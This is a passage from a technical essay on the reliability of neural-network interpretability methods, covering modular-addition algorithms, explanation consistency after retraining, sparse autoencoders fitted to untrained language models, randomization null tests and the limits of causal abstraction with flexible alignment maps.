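Clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1. Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on the inputs: it is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7. Networks make up for the low scores by combining several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

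Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score is of the distance between the two input numbers. The result was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network. The two networks give the same answers but different scores, so an explanation needs to account for this difference only if it is meant to explain the scores.

Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the same published networks, analyzing together all the units that work on one circle. They found that the values in the first layer of units after the attention step form nearly the same flat disc in both networks. They conclude that both kinds of network implement one algorithm, and that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.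 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single abstract algorithm in both, based on the idea that a number can be identified by its remainders when divided by several other numbers, but it acknowledges low-level differences between the networks.

Some of this dispute is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and proportionality suggests that this depends on what the description is meant to explain. "It combines positions on several circles" explains why both networks add correctly, but not why one of them gives a lower score to 1 + 7 than to 6 + 7.

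A good fit between a formula and a network's outputs doesn't show which procedure the network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the building blocks of each procedure explained 81% of the variance in artificial outputs generated from the other. To tell the two procedures apart, an experimenter has to look for cases where they should differ, such as numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

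### Training again from another random start

Networks trained from different random starts are not functionally equivalent. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained in the same way to do addition, but from different starts, had output scores with a correlation of 0.446. Explanations of such networks may differ because the method is unreliable, because the networks use different coordinates, or because they have learned different things.

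In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained networks with a different random seed or a different order of the training examples. They trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. They define the consistency of the explanations as 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the classifier's accuracy. Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right.

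For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, SHAP explanations were about 33% consistent and integrated gradients explanations were 17% consistent. On handwritten digits, SHAP explanations scored between 0 and 22% for several kinds of neural network and 94% for support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose training has a single best solution.

The measure is strict because a classifier may pick up a small but regular difference between two sets of maps that look alike to a doctor. A result of 33% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of each map changed. The X-ray networks were also right only about 76% of the time, and two of them could disagree on nearly half of the images. Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks, not the explanation methods, because standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency. If they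 are right, the explanations should have differed, and a method that gave the same map each time would have hidden the problem from the hospital.

Some of the internal differences between retrained networks are only a change of coordinates. McCann (2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to one copy and applied it to another. The autoencoder reconstructed the second copy's activations less accurately than if it had always returned their average. With a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, it performed almost as well as it had on the first copy.

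A rotation can't create similarity between two differently shaped sets of activations, so the copies must store information in much the same arrangement. They may still process it in different ways, which this test doesn't measure. The test shows that a failed transfer is poor evidence of a different mechanism until someone has tried to translate between the two copies' coordinates.

### Advice that survives retraining

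A rejected loan applicant may want advice on what to change to succeed next time. Researchers call such advice recourse. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) ask whether advice to raise one's income by $5,000 would still work after the bank retrains its model. Many models usually fit the data almost equally well, and advice that is correct for one may fail for another.

Their method looks for the smallest change that even the least favorable of these models would accept. Suppose the score is a weight times income in tens of thousands of dollars, the best-fitting weight is 2, and the bank lends at a score of 6. An income of $30,000 is enough. If models with weights from 1.5 to 2.5 fit almost as well, the least favorable one requires $40,000, and that is the advice. In general, the recommended application x has to satisfy

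θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

Here θ̂ᵀx is the best model's score, t is the score required and ε is how much worse another model may fit the training data. H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values. The square root is the safety margin, which equals half the income in the example. It is small where the training data constrain the weights tightly, so the method favors changes that have similar effects across the models.

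For neural networks, the guarantee covers only models that differ in the last layer, because Turbal and colleagues keep all the earlier layers fixed. Retraining from another random start changes every layer, so it can produce models that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Earlier work often required advice to survive any change that moved the weights by less than some distance. The rescaling example shows that this distance is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. Going from (2, 3) to (4, 1.5) is a move of 2.5 that changes no decision, while going from (2, 3) to (2, 2) is a move of only 1 and cuts every positive score by a third. Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, credit Hamman and colleagues with pointing out that advice should survive weight changes that leave the decision boundary alone. Their own definition of model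 change limits how far the new model's outputs may differ from the old ones on average. Under some further assumptions, they prove that the new model's score for the recommended application is unlikely to fall far below the old model's average score for similar applications. Advice is therefore safer if the old model would also approve most applications close to the recommended one.

Advice of this kind is stable in Woodward's sense, but it is less informative about the version in use. An applicant who is told they need $40,000 would get the loan today with $30,000. A bank could give both figures and explain that the lower one may not be enough after the next update.

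## Sparse autoencoders fitted to untrained language models

Researchers have run the randomization test on saliency maps and also on sparse autoencoders, the tool that McCann moved between copies of Pythia. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's activations into thousands of features. Another language model then describes each feature in words and scores the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the scores are often about as good when the model being explained has random weights as when it has been trained. This is a problem for the scores, but it is less clear what it implies about the features.

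### From activations to features

A single unit in a language model often responds to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They think a model may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of activation values. This can work if only a few features are present at a time.

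A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation x, computes a value z for each feature, and uses those values to build a copy x̂ of the activation:

- z = σ(Wx + b)
- x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The function σ sets most of the values to zero. The TopK version keeps only the k largest. The first line is the encoder, and the second is the decoder, which has a direction d for each feature. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

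Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4), an encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 3, 4 and 5. If k is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the largest result, 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. Researchers measure the quality of the copies by explained variance, which is 1 if every copy is perfect and 0 if the autoencoder always returns the average activation.

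The autoencoder learns only from activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not use information about how a feature affects the model's output.

### How another model labels the features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for labeling features. A language model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a label, such as "legal terms". A model then uses the label to make predictions about the feature, and researchers score the predictions and average the scores over many features. In OpenAI's 2023 version, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. EleutherAI, a research group, made scoring about 150 times cheaper, partly by asking the model simpler questions. In detection, the model picks out the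 passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature.

Some ways of scoring labels are too lenient. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If raters check only the pictures that activate the unit, "animal" and "pet" both get perfect scores. A better measure divides the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the label by the number that do at least one. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

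Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the scores fell. Only five passed. One that failed was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one.

Small differences between label scores mean little. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the scores vary mainly with choices such as the text collection, the sample of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels.

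### Trained and random versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

- In the fully re-randomized version, random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network.
- Another version was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.
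- The step-0 version was the network as it stood before training.
- The control was the trained network with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so the same word entered as different numbers each time.

The researchers fitted separate autoencoders to each version at several layers and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and answered the fuzzing questions. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's were near chance. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

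The gap was wider for small models, which fits a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one well. Using AUROC may also have hidden some differences, given its poor results in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

The features of the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of about 1.4. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-weight model had both high entropy and a high label score,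 whereas in the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores.

The control shows that entropy is only a rough sign of abstractness. Its features had high entropy because they activated on an arbitrary mixture of tokens, and their labels scored poorly.

The labels can also make a simple feature look abstract. One feature of a fully re-randomized network was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the label might think the random network represented the concept of authority.

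### Why random networks have features at all

A random layer can preserve features that are already in its input. Suppose the input is x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, so that two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂. Multiplying by a matrix W of random weights gives

Wx = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

The same two features are present with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder fitted to the output can find them. Real layers also include steps that this argument leaves out, such as setting negative values to zero. Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with such a step and found that their outputs were fairly easy to describe with a few features even when the inputs had no such structure. They don't know whether preserving structure from the input or creating it matters more in Pythia.

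In language, much of this structure comes from the tokens. Each token has its own embedding, even if the embedding is random, and any one token is absent from most passages. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argues that this explains the similar scores, because autoencoders still find features for single tokens in a random network, and "active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and check.

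The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 report on its random one-layer model. Many of that model's features responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable material, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret these features sensibly. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

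### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the subject model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. It compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random, but the encoder learns when each feature should be active. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, but the thresholds and directions are learned. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

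The subject models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The comparison included explained variance, label scores and two other tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies text, with 0.5 as chance. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma.

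| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The match depends on choosing the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on sparse probing but does worst on causal editing. They made 30 comparisons per test, across both subject models, two types of autoencoder and different ways of drawing the random numbers. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal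 editing. If there were no real differences, typically only one or two of the 30 would be significant. Each comparison also used only three training runs, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of equality.

Some of the causal editing results are probably close because of how the score is calculated. It averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0 and was at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder.

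The soft-frozen decoder is a harder case, because full training was never significantly better than it on causal editing. But this baseline can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, such as one the model uses. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to another direction, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681, compared with about 0.55 for fully random directions. A small learned adjustment therefore seems to be enough to achieve most of the editing score.

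Artificial activations built from 3,200 known features provide stronger evidence that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without finding most of the features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features, since rare ones contribute little to the average error.

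### Two different questions

In the earlier notation, where E(f, x) is the explanation of model f at input x, Heap and colleagues changed f by randomizing the subject model, which shows whether a score depends on what that model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues changed E by randomizing the autoencoder, which shows whether a score depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

A label's score can depend on the subject model's training but not the autoencoder's, or the reverse. Suppose a trained model gives all French text similar activations. Even a feature with random encoder weights might then respond mainly to French, and the label "French text" would score well because of what the subject model learned, even though the encoder had learned almost nothing. Conversely, an autoencoder may need a lot of training to find the direction for "Stark" in a subject model with random weights.

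Some measures respond to changes in the autoencoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. Scores for how well features matched concepts people had marked in the images were much lower for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations. Another measure, CKNNA, gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

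### A dead salmon and a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 places and a 5% threshold, about 50 would pass by chance.

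That correction is not enough for neural networks, because a result can be far better than chance and no better than what a random network gives. The paper therefore proposes to treat random computation as a null hypothesis, the assumption that a finding has to overcome. Researchers apply the same explanation method to B random networks of the same design and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

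If 3 of 100 random networks score as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them scores as high.

The paper tries this on probes. It trains a probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and does the same for 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained network were much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks.

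A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, and about 38% after random layers had processed those embeddings. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. An analyst who compared the last layer's result only with chance would have credited the layers with knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings already.

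### What the inputs already contain

The obvious objection is that an untrained network, unlike the dead salmon's brain, processes its input and can pass information on. Averaging a random network's activations over a review roughly records which words occur in it, and words like "awful" are good evidence of a negative review. The probe therefore succeeds by reading real information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point, warning that a layer that fails the test may still contain information about parts of speech, and that the test measures only what the trained network adds. Heap and colleagues similarly allow that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs.

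The reply seems right, and it follows from the earlier distinction between an explanation and a method. "This feature is active on 'Stark'" can be true of a random network, and if it is, a high score is correct. But the score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

A trained network may use a feature even if the feature is also present in a random network. In an untrained version of the bank's network, a probe might recover the applicant's debt from the two units, since both are mixtures of income and debt. But changing the debt changes the trained network's score, so the trained network uses the debt.

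If the reply is correct, the comparison should work better when the input doesn't already supply the concept. Some evidence for this comes from work by Karvonen and others, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single part of the input.

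### Evidence beyond the average score

If features from trained and untrained networks get similar average scores, the average isn't evidence that training produced the features. The features may still be very different, as the entropy results suggest. To find out whether a particular feature is learned, researchers need a measure that distinguishes trained from untrained networks.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a feature recurs after retraining the autoencoder. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%. For a GPT-2 with random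 weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though the features' labels could still score highly.

Recurrence across runs separates the two networks well, but a feature that doesn't recur may still be real. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each autoencoder had 16,384 features, so different runs on the random network may have learned features for different tokens. In the trained network, the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, but each run divided that region up differently.

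A feature's recurrence also doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether GPT-2 uses particular features, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and left out some of the features. Leaving out stable features made GPT-2 much worse at predicting the next token, while leaving out four times as many unstable ones had only a modest effect. An untrained GPT-2 can't serve as a comparison, because its predictions are already close to guesses.

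## Algorithms found in untrained networks by causal abstraction

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They change values inside the network and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of the method on the interventionist idea that explanations answer what-if questions. Researchers have also used the method to find algorithms in networks with random weights, so intervening on a network doesn't by itself avoid the problem with feature labels, which scored about as well on untrained language models as on trained ones.

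### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone proposes that it first computes s = x + y and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this by copying the value that some part of the network has for one input, the source, into the same part while the network processes another input, the base.

Suppose the network is a two-step network, with one hidden unit equal to x + y, another equal to z, and an output equal to their sum. It outputs 6 for the base (1, 2, 3). For the source (4, 1, 2), its first unit is 5. Replacing the first unit's value in the base run with that 5 changes the output to 5 + 3 = 8, which is what the algorithm gives when s is set to 5.

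A rival algorithm computes t = y + z and then adds x. Both algorithms give the same answer to every ordinary sum, so only the swaps can distinguish them. The table shows each algorithm's predictions if the network's first unit holds that algorithm's intermediate value.

| Base | Source | Network after the swap | "x + y first" predicts | "y + z first" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 1, 2) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
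| (4, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100% (4 out of 4) for "x + y first" and 25% (1 out of 4) for "y + z first".

Geiger and colleagues write the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

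L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. For every intervention i that ω covers, the network's state under i, translated by τ, must match the algorithm's state under ω(i).

### Alignment maps

Trained networks seldom store a variable in a single unit. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not find groups of units that represented whether each pair matched, but they found both comparisons after rotating a layer's activations.

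An alignment map, φ, is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. In an interchange intervention, a researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the coordinates for one variable from source to base, applies the inverse map φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts φ by gradient descent to make their outputs match as often as possible under corresponding interventions.

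The map can perform some of the computation that the algorithm attributes to the network. Suppose a one-step network also adds three numbers. It computes u = x + y + z directly from the inputs and has a leftover unit v = x + y. The output copies u and ignores v, so changing v has no effect, and the network doesn't use x + y to compute the sum.

The map s = v and r = u − v has the inverse v = s and u = s + r. For the base (1, 2, 3), u is 6 and v is 3, so s and r are both 3. For the source (4, 1, 2), s is 5. Swapping in the source's s leaves r at 3, so the inverse map gives u = 8 and v = 5, and the network outputs 8. The output matches the algorithm's prediction in the same way for every pair of inputs, so "x + y first" reaches 100%. But the inverse map added s and r, and the network then only copied u.

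Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with a similar structure. One part compares the first pair of inputs, and another computes the final answer directly from all four. With a suitable map, the circuit counts as comparing each pair separately and then comparing the results. In their view, whether it really implements that algorithm depends on which maps are admissible.

### Any network, any algorithm

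Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens when every invertible map is admissible. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is a map under which all the interchange interventions agree. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
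- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is large enough to assign a separate unit to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The two-step network breaks the second assumption because it has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map could recover y + z from those activations. Large networks lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, lose none with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

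In the proof, the map gives a new code to every set of activations that occurs in an ordinary run, and each coordinate of the code is enough by itself to identify the input. Suppose we want to interpret an adding network that loses no information as computing y + z first. We copy one coordinate from the code of the source input (4, 1, 2) into the code of the base input (1, 2, 3). No input produces the resulting mixed code, because the copied coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. The algorithm takes x = 1 from the base and y + z = 3 from the source, so it predicts 4. The inverse map therefore sends the mixed code to some activations for which the network outputs 4.

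To attribute "x + y first" to the network instead, one would map the same code to activations that make the network output 8. The inverse map is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every possible swap. Whoever builds the table uses the algorithm to work out the entries, so the network only has to be able to output 4 and 8.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

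### Learned maps on random networks

To find out, they used more flexible maps and repeated the experiment on pairs of objects. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. They compared three types of map, which left the activations unchanged, rotated them, or passed them through a separate invertible neural network. The test swaps used inputs that the map had not been trained on.

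With rotations as the map, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work, but with the neural network it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might therefore conclude that the two comparisons are easy to find in the early layers and harder to find later. Even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

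One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every type of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists for the trained network, but the trained map was apparently too small to represent it. With only 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55%.

The researchers then studied Pythia language models on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Accuracy depends only on which of the two names the model prefers.

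Of the four Pythia models the researchers tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learn this task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted the untrained versions of all four almost perfectly. It fitted the two smallest models less well after full training than before training. For the largest model, the most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to get the names right only after about 3,000 training steps. When the researchers repeated part of this with five other copies of that model, they failed to find a good map for one.

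These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also show that interchange intervention accuracy can fail the randomization test, as the label scores did.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. "(A and B) or (B and C)" is logically the same as "B and (A or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to follow one formula and some to follow the other, then tested each network for both. The table gives approximate accuracies for the second layer, where the intermediate steps were supposed to be.

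| Network trained to follow | Map | "(A and B) or (B and C)" | "B and (A or C)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | rotation | 100% | 75% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | flexible | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| B and (A or C) | rotation | 65% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | flexible | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right formula both times. With flexible maps, the score no longer showed which formula a network had learned.

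### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without learned maps, a network may have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

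They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. The average circuit had about 536 readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that could hold its intermediate values. They tried two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in such a network. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

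Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

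These totals probably exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But a network can contain redundant parts, and if two units both compute AND, an explanation can correctly assign AND to either one. The circuit search also removes the rest of the network, so it counts a part that could do the job alone even if the intact network hardly relies on it. The perfect scores for two different formulas are harder to dismiss, because the formulas disagree about which intermediate steps the network takes.

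Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. Any of them may be good enough if the goal is to predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This defense works as long as nobody goes beyond the tested interventions. An engineer who plans to remove a unit because it is unused according to one explanation needs to know whether that explanation is right.

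### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the 2025 theorem is to forbid flexible maps. Rotations identified the right formula in the networks with known algorithms, and in the largest Pythia model their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even they may add something that isn't in the model's own computation.

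Restricting the map also risks missing variables that a network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues mention that some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, store symbols in a form no linear map can separate. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

Linear maps can also combine features that don't interact in the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before and still writes "the woman is". The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the idle unit and this direction into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between sentences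 about men and women then switches the verb between "is" and "are", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

The one-step adding network works in the same way, because the map connects the unused v to u, which sets the output. No rotation of its two units would get every swap right, so allowing only rotations helps in this case, but it is not enough in general. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

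The researchers found such features in real models by using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they made the subject's gender control the verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. After training, the map did this well, although rotations alone had not.

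Deleting the two coordinates from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely depends on them. The researchers note that it might compensate for a deleted part, but they also found that, with a similar map, the information about the carry could change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. So this map probably didn't find Llama's variable for the carry, if it has one.

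They also propose a useful check, which is to move the activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and record how the output changes. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the direction that separated the inputs was also the one that changed the output. For the two spurious features, these directions were at right angles.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has no entries for. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and the rotation fairly accurate.

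This is the best evidence that causal abstraction can tell a trained network from an untrained one, but testing on new inputs only detects maps that rely on memorization. In the experiment on pairs of objects, the objects were random lists of numbers, so almost every test input was new, and random networks still scored above 80%. The networks with known formulas were also tested on new inputs, and flexible maps still matched them to both formulas. A sufficiently flexible map can learn to carry out the algorithm itself, in which case it also works on new inputs.

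### Better diagnosis and better statistics

Two methods from 2026 give researchers more information about a score. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs into those where an explanation works and those where it fails. They start with a task that the network performs reliably and keep only the inputs it gets right. They then link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

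In one test, researchers trained GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. For most of the inputs where this explanation worked, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C. Because the place held only C, the researchers added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure uncovered the rest of the formula.

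The method is useful when a score is well above chance but not perfect. Requiring reliable performance also rules out untrained networks at the start. But when a flexible map lets a wrong algorithm score nearly 100%, as with the two logic formulas, there are hardly any failures to study.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds confidence intervals. If researchers fix the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the measured accuracy is within ε of its true average as long as

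n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 738 swaps. The paper also gives intervals that remain valid if researchers check results as they come in and stop early. It requires them to state which inputs and interventions the average covers, so accuracy on familiar names and accuracy on new names would be separate claims. But it takes the alignment map as given, so if a lookup table matches the algorithm on every swap, testing more swaps will only make the perfect score more certain.

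### What it means to change a variable

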